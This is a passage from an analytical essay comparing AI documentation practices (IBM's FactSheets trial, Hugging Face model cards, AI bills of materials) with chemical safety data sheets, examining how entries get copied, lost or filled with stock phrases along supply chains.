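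- Model A helped investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, to find relevant passages in insurance policies.
- Model B, already in its 21st version, predicted the relative risk of death during a hospital stay.
- Model C, still in development, identified patients at risk of surgical complications.
- Model D identified groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did.

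The staff finished the FactSheets for models A and B and wrote at least a first draft of the other two. Piorkowski and colleagues held 17 interviews with 16 people. Seven interviews were with members of the FactSheets teams, one of whom spoke about two models, and ten were with readers of the finished FactSheets, seven for model A and three for model B. Most team members were also the people who knew the facts, so the trial hardly tested the exchange between a FactSheets team and a separate producer like Priya.

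To save time, one member of the model A team skipped the first step, which is to find out what readers need. He filled in an example from IBM's FactSheets website and showed readers the result. Much of it was wrong for them, and the team "rewrote quite a lot of it". After that, his colleagues decided to speak to potential readers first. Three of the six team members called this step the most important of the seven. This is only one case, but it is the trial's best evidence that the step helps, because the same team tried working with and without it on the same model.

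Another member of the team turned the method into a six-week schedule for colleagues. The model A team also began to show each reader the relevant part of the FactSheet as soon as that part was ready. The later teams kept this change and started from model A's template instead of designing their own.

Piorkowski and colleagues regard the reuse of the template as a success, since the models differed in type, use and maturity. But reuse also shortened the work of identifying readers, which the first team had learned not to skip. Both members of the model A team said the method had helped them identify new readers, while nobody on the later teams said so. The later teams may have had the same kinds of reader, all within one organisation. They may also have searched less, because a team that starts with a finished template has less reason to look for readers the template missed. The trial was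 too small to tell which explanation is right.

Team members in five of the seven interviews said that the method had uncovered new things to document, such as regulatory requirements and the technology needed to run the model. Those in all seven said it would make documentation more consistent. Those in only four said it had made useful documentation easier to create, and those in only three said it had improved their documentation practices.

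Team members spent between 6 and 24 hours each. In a later summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Piorkowski and colleagues give this range as the time needed for one FactSheet, which is too low, because several people worked on each finished one. The two members of the model A team spent 15 and 24 hours, 39 in total. The three on model B spent a total of 33 hours. These totals exclude the readers' time, and the team members' most common complaint was the difficulty of scheduling meetings with readers.

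### How the readers judged the FactSheets

The ten readers gave the FactSheets high ratings on a seven-point scale for completeness, supporting evidence, vocabulary, ease of understanding, layout, presentation and organisation. They liked having one document that led to the rest, because they had previously had to search through colleagues, links and old spreadsheets. A reader who worked on regulatory matters thought it could save them three meetings with five or six people.

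Readers also valued text they could reuse. A consultant was pleased that she could "lift this paragraph" from the FactSheet and put it into a document for a client, knowing that the organisation had approved the wording. One team had shortened its description of the problem for this purpose. Reusing text saves work and keeps the wording consistent, but if someone later corrects the FactSheet, the client still has the old paragraph.

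Despite the high ratings, seven of the ten readers said something was missing. A business analyst did not know which scores were good and which were bad. A researcher wanted the limitations of the data and a definition of bias. The regulatory reader wanted the known risks and the measures taken against them. Their absence is a serious gap, since chemical safety data sheets exist mainly to state hazards. Piorkowski and colleagues take the variety of these requests as further evidence that different readers need different documents. The omissions may also show that the teams stopped too early, since on average they did only two rounds with readers.

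One reader, who worked with customers on model B, saw no advantage over the documentation she already knew. The other nine preferred the FactSheet.

### What the trial can show

The trial is fairly good evidence that people without training in design can follow the method. The team members were data scientists, engineers and a manager, and they produced documents that their colleagues wanted to use. Most proposals for AI documentation lack such evidence. Of the 37 reviewed in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), only eight included any evidence from implementation.

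The readers' ratings are weaker evidence. All three evaluators had helped design the method, and Hind leads IBM's FactSheets project. Readers may be kinder about a document when the people questioning them designed the method used to write it. There were only ten readers, and no comparison group spent the same number of hours documenting similar models without the seven steps. Part of the improvement may have come from the time alone, because any team that spends 33 hours gathering scattered information into one place will probably produce something better than what it had.

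Piorkowski and colleagues call the healthcare team independent, but it probably worked for IBM. *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, the version of the method that Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues published in 2021, mentions trials with three teams "within our company" and gives the same maximum of 24 hours, about half of it spent on readers' feedback. If these are the same trials, the team was independent of the researchers but not of their employer.

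The readers, including those who dealt with customers or regulation, belonged to the same organisation as the writers. Colleagues usually want each other to know a model's weaknesses, and they can ask if something is unclear. A customer gets only what the supplier chooses to send, and the supplier wants to make a sale. The trial therefore did not test documentation passed between companies, which is where safety data sheets have failed.

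The evaluation did not test accuracy either. None of the seven ratings measured whether the statements were true, and the evaluators did not compare the FactSheets with the models. High ratings from readers cannot replace an outside check like the one Kolp, Williams and Burtan made of safety data sheets.

Nobody returned after the three months to see whether the FactSheets were still correct. This matters because the method ends with templates. In the seventh step the FactSheets team improves the questions for future FactSheets, but no step makes a named person responsible for correcting one already in use. The template for model A had a contact field, so a reader who noticed an error would know whom to write to, but that person would have no stated duty to act. Hind and colleagues had required a new FactSheet for every change to a model, but they did not say who should write it.

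### IBM's product

IBM announced in December 2020 that it would turn the research into a product. The product would include a template for defining which facts a business collects, software to capture them automatically, and reports for different audiences (Dobrin, 2020). According to IBM's *AI Factsheets*, the company now supports the product only as part of watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI models.

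The product is strongest at recording events as they happen, which is where the developers of 2019 were weakest. When someone trains, evaluates or deploys a model, the software records it, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. The manual for an older version, IBM's *Tracking models with AI Factsheets*, said users did not have to do anything to update a factsheet. This can be true only of facts a computer can observe. As Hind and colleagues pointed out, a person has to state what a model is for and where it should not be used. Automatic recording can also remove information. For some assets the factsheet keeps only the latest evaluation, and IBM warns that a test after release overwrites the pre-release result.

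Customers can still tailor the contents. IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet* (2025) explains how to add fields for an organisation's own needs, and administrators can change what appears in a report. This corresponds to the third step of the method. Interviews should come first, but IBM leaves them to the customer, so an administrator can add fields without having spoken to any readers. IBM has also added some uniform questions. Sosa (2026), in *Securing AI Risk*, announced a standard risk assessment for AI agents that covers their training data, inputs and output behaviour.

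The product gives a named person some responsibility. Each factsheet belongs to a "use case", a record of the business problem and the models that address it. IBM expects the owner of the use case to keep its status up to date, for example by marking it "Under revision" when a model falls below its performance thresholds. But the owner's duty is to track the model's progress, not to check that the description is true. According to IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases*, a new record needs only a name and a place in an inventory, while the description of the problem and the risk level are optional.

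### FactSheets outside IBM

The largest later study looked at a form based on IBM's FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José founded in 2023, created the form, which has 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to government. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that an agency needs to make a decision. Agencies wanted to use the form to check products before buying them, while suppliers often treated it as marketing or a low-risk obligation. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether the form was complete.

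These results are much worse than those of the healthcare trial, but the seven steps may not be the reason. The coalition used one form for every supplier and relied on voluntary answers, many of them public, from companies with something to sell. Any of these could explain the poor answers. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation between supplier and agency than as an assessment by itself. The IBM method allows something close to that, since Carmen and Priya can talk to each other.

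Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* shows how an organization can adopt a template without the method. The county acknowledges that IBM's project "heavily inspired" the form, which also has 23 fields and is probably a version of the coalition's. The county took the form's sample answers, which are presented as a fictitious company's, largely from IBM's FactSheet for a model that classifies sounds. One answer describes a web portal that reports the system's effect on "transit performance". This has nothing to do with classifying sounds, and somebody presumably copied it from another product's form.

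## Copying from supplier to supplier and from model to model

The stray transit answer in Sacramento County's form does little harm, because any reader can see that it belongs to another product. A copied entry in a safety data sheet is harder to spot, because it usually concerns the right chemical. Suppliers routinely copy such entries, and the law often allows it.

### The right to rely on a supplier's sheet

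Suppose a xylene manufacturer wrongly concludes that the evidence is too weak to add H335, the hazard statement for respiratory irritation. A paint manufacturer buys the xylene and copies its stated hazards into heading 3 of the paint's sheet. It also uses them to classify the paint under heading 2, so the paint lacks the warning too. A wholesaler passes the sheet on to a decorating firm, which reads it and decides that its painters need no extra ventilation. Four companies have now accepted the same conclusion, but only the xylene manufacturer looked at the evidence.

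American law permits each of these steps. Under OSHA's standard, the manufacturer of a mixture may rely on the current sheets for its ingredients, unless it knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that a sheet misstates or omits something required. Distributors have to pass the information on. Employers have to classify a chemical only if they choose not to rely on the manufacturer. OSHA revised the standard in 2024 but kept employers' right to rely on the manufacturer. Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024), a draft comparison of the old and new texts, lists no change to the rule on mixtures.

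According to REACHonline's *Article 4*, which reproduces that article of the EU's CLP Regulation, a distributor may use a classification that another company in the supply chain derived under the regulation. A company further down the chain may do the same if it does not change the product's composition. A paint manufacturer changes the composition by mixing ingredients, so it must classify the paint itself, but it still starts from what its suppliers stated about the ingredients.

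The British rule is much the same. According to *Duties of a GB-based distributor*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a company that only stores and sells chemicals can rely on its suppliers, while one that reformulates them must classify the result. The United States defines distributors slightly more narrowly. Under OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026), even a company that only repackages a chemical counts as a manufacturer.

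The European Commission (2019) gave two reasons for letting distributors rely on their suppliers' classifications. A distributor by definition does not change a chemical's composition, so the classification will not change either. The distributor can also reasonably assume that the supplier has met its obligations and classified the chemical correctly.

The point about composition is sound, but it shows only that the distributor adds no new error. The assumption about suppliers is much weaker. Under heading 2, REF-11 inspectors found wrong or incomplete classifications more often than any other fault. The authorities also do not approve suppliers' classifications in advance. In Britain they may look into a classification if a problem arises, according to HSE's *How does classification work?*, but otherwise the government does not check it.

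A better argument for letting formulators rely on the sheets they receive is that a paint company with forty ingredients would otherwise have to search the toxicological literature for each one, usually knowing less about it than its maker does. Small companies would probably make more mistakes doing this than they now copy from their suppliers' sheets.

The American exception for errors that a diligent company should notice is meant to limit the damage, but it works best when a company can compare sources. If the paint manufacturer buys xylene from two suppliers and only one lists H335, it has reason to ask why. ECHA's *About the CLP Regulation* advises companies to contact their supplier in this situation. A manufacturer with a single xylene supplier would not see this discrepancy. Harmonised hazards are easier to check, because any European company can look them up.

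### REF-5 and the copied safety reports

European inspectors measured one kind of copying in 2017, in the REF-5 project on extended safety data sheets. A company that registers at least ten tonnes a year of a hazardous substance must write a chemical safety report, which assesses people's and the environment's exposure to the substance in each use. The exposure scenarios attached to an extended sheet come from this report, so a fault in the report can reach every customer.

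According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), inspectors carried out 898 inspections in 29 countries and found at least one infringement at 18% of the companies. They also compared exposure scenarios with the reports they were based on, and in 63% of 190 cases the scenarios were exact copies.

The inspectors checked whether the safety data sheet agreed with the report, not whether either was correct. The information on protecting workers and the information on protecting the environment each matched in 92% of cases. A company that copied a report's mistakes into its sheet would pass this check, but could fail it by correcting them only in the sheet.

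While preparing material for the inspectors, ECHA's own staff separately checked the quality of 50 chemical safety reports covering 42 substances. They found missing exposure scenarios, incorrect exposure estimates, models applied to situations they were not designed for, and protective measures too vague to follow. ECHA concluded that in most cases companies had copied these faults into their extended sheets.

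ECHA reached that conclusion by combining findings from two sets of documents. The reports had serious faults, and 63% of companies copied their reports exactly. ECHA did not trace individual faults from the 50 reports into the sheets or say how many of the 50 were faulty. The conclusion is plausible because an exact copy repeats any fault in the original, but it assumes that companies with faulty reports copy them about as often as other companies do. They may well copy them more often, since a company that wrote a careless report is unlikely to rewrite it for its customers.

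Companies also copied material their customers did not need. Of 456 companies, 77% sent the same annex to every customer. A third of the annexes contained more than ten exposure scenarios, and 36% of the sheets with several scenarios had no table of contents to help the reader find the right one.

In 10% of 257 cases, the sheet's advice on protecting workers under headings 7 and 8 did not match the scenarios in its annex. Inspectors also saw sheets that gave different values for the highest safe exposure in the main text and the annex. One would expect such mismatches if a company copied the two parts from different sources without reading them together.

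A customer who notices an error can report it, and the supplier can then correct the original for everyone. REF-5 provides mixed evidence on how often customers report problems. Among 246 suppliers further down the chain, 18% had identified a recommended measure as inappropriate or unnecessary, and nearly all of these had told their own supplier. But 43% of 258 had found a use that the sheet did not cover, and most of those had not reported it. Of the end users who had received no exposure scenarios, 92% had not asked why.

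Inspectors found that 226 of 304 companies had received no questions about hazards from customers in a year. Given what ECHA found in the reports, it is more likely that customers had not checked than that they were satisfied. Most suppliers had routines for incoming sheets, such as looking for the registration number (87%) or an exposure scenario (81%), but these only establish that an entry is there.

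### Identical errors and differing errors

REF-5 compared a document with its known source. Usually a researcher has only the finished sheets and must infer copying from the errors in them. Correct entries are little help, since two companies that classify a substance correctly will agree without any contact. A shared mistake is more suspicious because two companies are less likely to make the same one independently.

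For *Inconsistent health hazard information across safety data sheets*, Lee, Povey and colleagues (2024) collected the sheets for 473 cleaning products in the catalogue from which the National Health Service in England and Wales buys its supplies. They recorded the hazards listed for each ingredient under heading 3. Of the 229 substances they found, 64 had a harmonised classification, and for 25 of those (39%) at least one sheet omitted a hazard that the classification required.

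The 39% is a share of substances, not of sheets. A substance counts among the 25 even if nearly all its sheets were complete, as was true of some of these examples.

| Substance | Sheets | Sheets with an omission | Suppliers | Suppliers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Isothiazolinone mixture (a preservative) | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Peracetic acid | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
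| Isopropyl alcohol | 52 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Sodium hydroxide | 41 | 2 | 14 | 1 |

Glutaraldehyde is a disinfectant that can cause asthma. All seven sheets came from one supplier and lacked H335, the code for respiratory irritation, although the harmonised classification includes it. If the supplier had looked up the hazards separately for each product and missed H335 one time in ten, the chance of missing it all seven times would be one in ten million. The supplier almost certainly made one mistake and repeated it, probably by keeping a single record for glutaraldehyde and copying it into each sheet.

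The supplier may have copied that record from the glutaraldehyde maker's sheet or made the mistake itself. Lee and colleagues did not collect the ingredient makers' sheets, which could have settled the question. They suggest that suppliers judge hazards differently, lack data, or leave hazards out on purpose to make a product look better, but they do not offer copying as an explanation. None of their three explanations fits glutaraldehyde well. The hazard was on the official list, so the supplier needed neither data nor judgement. The same sheets did warn of respiratory sensitisation, which a supplier trying to hide hazards would have had more reason to omit because it is more alarming than irritation.

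The errors differed among the sheets for isopropyl alcohol. Six of 52 sheets lacked a required hazard, and at least one supplier had both complete and incomplete sheets for the substance. A company that inserted one record everywhere would not have produced this result. Different employees may have written the sheets, the company may have left an old one unrevised, or it may have bought the alcohol from two makers and copied a different sheet each time. Differing errors therefore rule out a single shared source, but not copying.

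Identical errors can also suggest copying where there was none. All nine sheets for the isothiazolinone mixture, from three suppliers, lacked H318, the statement for serious eye damage. The suppliers may have copied from one another or from a common supplier, or each may have decided independently that H318 added nothing, because the mixture's harmonised classification also includes H314, which warns of severe skin burns and eye damage. An error that no supplier would have a reason to make would be better evidence of copying. If three suppliers all gave xylene a flash point of 42 degrees instead of 24, for example, it would be very unlikely that each had transposed the digits independently.

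Lee and colleagues compared the sheets with one another for substances without a harmonised classification. They found 109 such substances on more than one sheet, and for 31 of them the sheets listed different hazards. For sodium silicate, only eight of 18 sheets listed the most common combination of hazards. So companies are not all copying from the same few originals. For the other 78 substances the sheets matched, which could mean that the suppliers copied or that they were all correct.

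### How errors build up over several handovers

A simple model can show how much checking matters. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that every entry in a sheet is correct at first, and that each company that passes the sheet on spoils 5% of the entries that are still correct, for example through a bad translation. Without checks, spoiled entries stay spoiled. After four handovers, about 81% of the entries (0.95⁴) are still correct and about 19% are wrong.

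Now suppose that each company also corrects half of the wrong entries it receives. If *w* is the share of wrong entries that arrive, the share that leaves is

0.5*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*).

The first term is the errors that survive the check, and the second is the new ones. The share stops rising at 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, where errors disappear as fast as they appear.

| Handovers | Wrong entries, no checking | Wrong entries, half of errors corrected |
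|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

Checking also makes the original's quality matter less. If 20% of the entries are wrong at the start, 35% are wrong after four handovers without checks, but only about 10% with checks.

The model overestimates the errors that copying adds, because a company that forwards a sheet unchanged adds none, and most of the REF-5 copies were of this kind. New errors come from translating, shortening, retyping and combining sheets. Inspectors in REF-5 reported poor translations that could introduce errors, but they did not count them.

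The model is too optimistic in treating the supply chain as a line, because real supply chains branch. If a xylene maker omits a hazard, the omission may reach the sheets for hundreds of paints, glues and cleaning products. A glue manufacturer that notices the omission and corrects its own sheet helps only its own customers unless it also tells the xylene maker. The assumption that each company corrects half of the errors is also optimistic if three quarters of suppliers receive no questions about hazards all year.

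### What the card of a derivative model keeps

AI models branch in the same way. A developer downloads a model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) or quantises it (stores its numbers less precisely to save memory), and publishes the result, which others may adapt again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relationships for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over several generations.

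Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card is on average only about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. This suggests that developers do not copy model cards as closely as chemical suppliers copy exposure scenarios. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase, inserted by fine-tuning software, that marks text as automatically generated.

The length of a model card is an imperfect measure of its content, because a developer can link to the parent model's card instead of repeating it. For facts about the parent, a link may be better than a copy because it leads to the current version. But the reader then has to follow the link and work out which parts of the parent's card still apply.

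Another result suggests that copying is not the main process. Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata, short labels for things like task, language and licence. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent. If each developer had kept the parent's description and made a few random changes, each derivative would have been closer to the parent than to the other derivatives. The derivatives seem instead to have changed in the same direction, perhaps because their developers used the same tools and had similar aims. Model cards were also more alike within a family than between random models, so something does pass down, but the comparison does not distinguish copied sentences from shared vocabulary.

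Licences provide the clearest evidence that information changes as it passes from model to model. Each model on the platform has a licence that sets out what users may do with it. In nearly 48,000 of 320,065 cases (15%), the derivative had a different licence from its parent. These changes tended to remove restrictions. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Its most common replacements were the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which contain no such conditions.

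Some of these changes may be legitimate, and Laufer and colleagues say only that they might violate the original terms. A change that does violate them is like a lost hazard statement, because the next developer sees "MIT" and has no obvious reason to check the licences of earlier models in the family. If 15% of licences changed at every step, independently of one another, about 48% of models four generations after the original would have at least one licence change in their ancestry.

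Even careful developers can find it hard to establish what a model inherited. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two had a model card, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The cards rarely explained in a standard way how other models had influenced the one described. A developer may train a model on text that another model generated, or on another model's ratings of good and bad answers. Users then cannot tell whether how a model refuses dangerous requests comes from its own developer or from an upstream model, which Chae and colleagues call a hidden heritage problem.

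They also found that cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another. The developers may have reused their own text, as the glutaraldehyde supplier apparently did, or they may have a consistent house style.

Sometimes it is unclear which model is the parent. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, studied 2,214 papers on small and derivative language models, along with 191,375 Hugging Face repositories. Only 18% of the paper records had both usable evidence of the parent model and concrete evidence of what the developers had released. In a check of 200 cases, experts could identify a single parent in 28% and at least the model family in 79%. The check was meant to test the method, so 28% is not an estimate for all models. Knowing the family is not enough to find the right card, because one family can contain models of different sizes and versions with different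 test results. Similarly, a paint's safety data sheet that lists only "a petroleum solvent" does not tell the reader that the solvent is xylene.

Copying may be more common in system cards. A large AI company that publishes one every few months has a reason to start from the last one, just as the healthcare organisation in the FactSheets trial reused its first template. Reusing the description of a test method would be harmless if the method had not changed, but reusing a result would be a problem. Anyone comparing successive cards would therefore have to check whether the company had run the test again for each repeated result.

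### When a copied safety claim becomes false

The European Commission's argument for distributors depends on the composition staying the same. Someone who uploads an exact copy of a model to another website is like a distributor, and the original card remains as accurate as it was. A developer who fine-tunes the model is like the paint manufacturer, who must classify the new product.

Fine-tuning is the harder case. OSHA defines a mixture as a combination of substances that do not react with one another, so the xylene in a paint is still xylene, and the hazards listed for it under heading 3 still apply. Fine-tuning is closer to a chemical reaction than to mixing. It adjusts the same numbers that produced the parent model's behaviour, including its refusals, so the new model does not contain its parent the way paint contains xylene.

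Suppose a parent model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a test, and its card says "the model refused 98% of dangerous requests". A developer fine-tunes it on conversations between doctors and patients, so that it will discuss drugs and overdoses frankly, and copies the sentence unchanged into the new card. There, "the model" refers to the derivative, which might refuse 98%, 90% or 60%. If the developer had written "the parent model refused 98%", the sentence would still be true, though of limited use to someone who wants to know about the derivative.

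Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's listed task differed from its parent's in 23% of inheritances, for instance changing from generating text to classifying it. A parent's test results are unlikely to be informative about a derivative that does a different task. When the task stays the same, copying the parent's results is more tempting, and it is harder to recognise that they are out of date.

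Quantised models fall between the two positions. Their developers usually want the model to behave as before while using less memory, so they would be inclined to copy the parent's claims. But they have changed the stored numbers, and would have to test whether the change affects safety. American chemical law would probably treat these developers as manufacturers, since it does the same with companies that only repackage chemicals.

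The loss of text that Laufer and colleagues found may therefore prevent some errors. A copied safety claim may misinform a derivative's users, whereas users who find nothing on safety at least have a reason to run a test. None of these studies measured how often developers copy safety claims, or how often the copied claims are false. To find out, somebody would have to pick derivatives whose cards repeat a parent's result and run the same test on them.

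### Combining the FactSheets of several components

A company that builds a service from several models has the same problem as a chemical formulator. It receives a FactSheet for each component and must write one for the whole service. Arnold and colleagues warned that a service made of safe components may itself be unsafe.

A paint manufacturer has rules for classifying the hazards of its paint. It can use test data for the paint if there are any. Otherwise, it can compare the paint with similar tested mixtures, using what the GHS calls bridging principles, or work from the hazards and concentrations of the ingredients. These rules have limits, as the Lodi explosion showed, and the 2024 American revision now requires suppliers to consider the products of chemical reactions in known or reasonably anticipated uses. But the rules give two competent companies a fair chance of reaching the same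 classification from the same ingredients.

No comparable rule exists for AI services. A service might use three models to transcribe telephone calls, translate them into English and flag the complaints, with each model's FactSheet reporting an accuracy of 95%. If errors were independent and any error spoiled the final result, the service would be right about 86% of the time. Its actual accuracy could be lower, because the translation model's supplier may have tested it on clean written text rather than transcripts with mistakes, or higher, because a complaint often remains recognisable when a few words are wrong.

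When a company combines models, it can still copy some entries from the component FactSheets to the combined one without a new test. The names of the suppliers and the sources of the training data stay the same. Each licence's restrictions still apply to its component, so the combined FactSheet should list them all. But accuracy, bias and resistance to manipulated inputs depend on how the components interact, so the company has to measure them on the finished service.

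## Forms that are complete but say little

A company may have to fill in a subsection about a property of its product that it has not measured. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/878* (2020), which sets out the current contents of European safety data sheets, does not allow blank subsections. A supplier that does not know a basic property such as the flash point must say so and give the reason "where possible". Writing "no data available" is quicker and easier than explaining why the data are missing.

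The entry "no data available" is a useful warning when it is true, but unless the supplier gives a reason, the reader cannot tell whether the supplier searched the literature and found nothing or never looked.

Advice on precautions has stock phrases of its own. Here are two possible entries for an invented degreasing fluid, with invented figures.

| | Heading 8, hand protection |
|---|---|
| Vague | Wear suitable gloves. |
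| Useful | For dipping parts: butyl rubber gloves, 0.7 mm thick, breakthrough time over 8 hours. For wiping up splashes: nitrile gloves, 0.4 mm thick, breakthrough time 30 minutes. Change nitrile gloves after any splash. |

The vague entry is true of nearly every hazardous liquid, so a supplier can put it in any sheet without risk of error, but the employer still has to find out which gloves the fluid soaks through. The useful entry could be wrong, but an employer can use it to decide which gloves to buy, and an inspector can check it against test results.

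### Where the stock phrases come from

Many suppliers write their sheets with special software. According to *Consultancies and Software for the Compilation of Safety Data Sheets*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, these programs include libraries of ready-made phrases and tools for classifying chemicals. Sphera, which sells such software, advertises more than 25,000 phrases and a compliant sheet "in seconds".

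A library of standard phrases is useful because an expert can translate each phrase once, and Finnish and Portuguese customers then get the same advice. ECHA's *New version 3 of the ESCom standard phrase catalogue published* gives consistency throughout the supply chain as the purpose of one such catalogue, which covers exposure scenarios. Hazard statements are also stock phrases, and they work well because each has a precise meaning, unlike "suitable gloves", which could mean any gloves.

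A vague entry could begin with the sheet's author entering the ingredients of the degreasing fluid into a program, which classifies the fluid as a skin irritant and proposes a phrase about gloves. To name the glove material, the author would need to know how quickly the fluid gets through particular gloves, and the program may not contain that information. If the author accepts the phrase anyway, the heading is filled in but the material is still not named. BAuA warns that qualified staff must check the data for quality and plausibility, and states that it has not checked the programs on its own list. For those who prefer to start from an empty form, BAuA's *Practical help for correct and complete information in safety data sheets* recommends using one together with a European phrase catalogue. It also encourages readers to ask suppliers for more information if they need it.

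Inspection may add to the problem, because an inspector needs to know about gloves to object to a vague sentence about them, but needs no expertise to spot a blank. REF-1 checked only availability and form. Later inspectors judged the contents too, so a supplier who relies on stock phrases takes some risk, though less than one who leaves blanks.

### The 2019 review, heading by heading

By 2017 ECHA's Enforcement Forum had concluded that inspections alone were not solving the problem, and it set up a working group with industry associations. Inspectors from 12 countries assessed 197 sheets, most of them for mixtures. ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) gives separate figures for missing entries and entries that were present but inadequate. The table shows some of these figures.

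| Heading and item | Sheets checked | Missing | Inadequate | Total at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses advised against | 194 | 125 | 4 | 66% |
| 1. Emergency telephone number | 195 | 28 | 56 | 43% |
| 2. Classification | 127 | 7 | 36 | 34% |
| 3. Concentrations of ingredients | 180 | 28 | 10 | 21% |
| 7. Safe handling | 81 | 2 | 28 | 37% |
| 8. National exposure limits | 148 | 49 | 18 | 45% |
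| 8. Personal protection | 169 | 19 | 66 | 50% |
| 9. Basic physical and chemical properties | 182 | 7 | 47 | 30% |
| 10. Reactivity | 83 | 14 | 5 | 23% |
| 11. Toxicological effects | 166 | 8 | 55 | 38% |
| 12. Toxicity to wildlife | 164 | 24 | 29 | 32% |
| 15. Laws specific to the product | 170 | 28 | 37 | 38% |

Of the 30 faulty entries on safe handling, 28 contained text, as did 55 of the 63 on toxicological effects. A program that checked only for blanks would have passed nearly all of these entries. In their remarks on handling, the inspectors repeatedly mentioned advice to use "sufficient" or "good" ventilation. On protective equipment, they mentioned missing glove materials and thicknesses.

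Some entries were specific but meant for another country. Sheets listed American, British or German exposure limits for customers elsewhere, apparently because someone had translated the text without replacing the numbers.

The inspectors remarked that 30 sheets had subsections under heading 12 that were blank or contained only "No data" or something similar, without an explanation. Seven sheets gave no ecological data even though they listed ingredients classified as hazardous to aquatic life. Somebody must have had evidence for those classifications, so "no data" would have been false there as well as unhelpful.

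ECHA warns that its sample may not be representative, so the percentages cannot be taken as rates for the European market. Not every missing entry was a breach of the law, either. Suppliers have to list uses advised against only "where applicable", and ECHA thought this ambiguous requirement might explain many of the gaps. The highest rate in the review, 94%, was for details of control banding, a simplified way of choosing precautions, but ECHA suspected that most suppliers left these out because they had not used the method.

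The classification faults are harder to excuse because the sheets themselves contained some of the evidence of them. In six sheets, heading 9 gave an extreme pH, meaning the product was strongly acidic or alkaline, but heading 2 did not classify it accordingly. Other sheets listed ingredients in concentration ranges so wide that the upper end would have required a stricter classification. An author who fills in the headings one at a time may miss contradictions that anyone reading the whole sheet could notice.

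ECHA advised those responsible for the sheets to press software companies for templates that comply with the law. It wanted the software to provide the telephone number and opening hours of each country's poison centre, leave room for advice on particular uses, and compare the toxicity data with the classification. It also reminded formulators not to rely on software alone when classifying mixtures.

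ECHA wanted suppliers to write "not relevant" instead of leaving an irrelevant section empty, and proposed making this the default in their software. This could backfire, because a default also appears when the author has done nothing. A reader who sees a blank under "air contaminants formed during use" can at least suspect that nobody considered the question, while an automatic "not relevant" suggests that somebody did. It would be safer for the software to make the author choose a reason, although a hurried author could still pick any reason on the list.

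### What AI developers leave out

No law forbids blanks in most AI factsheets, and developers leave many. The largest early survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, using keywords to detect each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
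|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, and much less often described how well it worked or where it failed. They may have found the training section easier because they could copy settings from their own code. Writing about limitations takes judgement, and Hugging Face's user research found it to be one of the hardest parts of a model card.

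The sections that did exist contained some stock phrases. In the 100 most downloaded cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. One developer warned that a model built by further training BERT, an older language model, might share its biases. That is true of almost any derivative model, and like "wear suitable gloves" it omits the specifics the reader needs.

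Two model-building tools generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections from template text. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the tools tracked the carbon emissions from training. The stock wording did no harm here, since it came with a measurement of the particular model.

Writing a fuller model card doesn't have to take long. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of models, but there was no clear effect in the other, so developers can't count on a fuller card to bring more downloads. The employee also lacked the developers' private knowledge of their models' faults.

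*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent survey, rated 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability (how well people can understand the model's decisions). The much higher rate for evaluation may be due more to which cards were chosen than to any progress since 2022.

AI bills of materials provide the clearest example of fields that are filled in but uninformative. These are machine-readable lists of a model's components, licence, data and other details. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate 97,940 of these lists. The description field had an entry in 99.99% of them, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description instead of a placeholder.

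The program probably caused many of these placeholders. It also left the intended-use field empty in all 97,940 documents, although many cards cover the subject. *Learning From the Best* (2026), for example, found sections on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of 18 popular cards. The 0.22% is therefore poor evidence about the developers' writing, but much better evidence that software can fill a compulsory field without providing any information, as chemical authoring programs can.

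### What a match with a template can show

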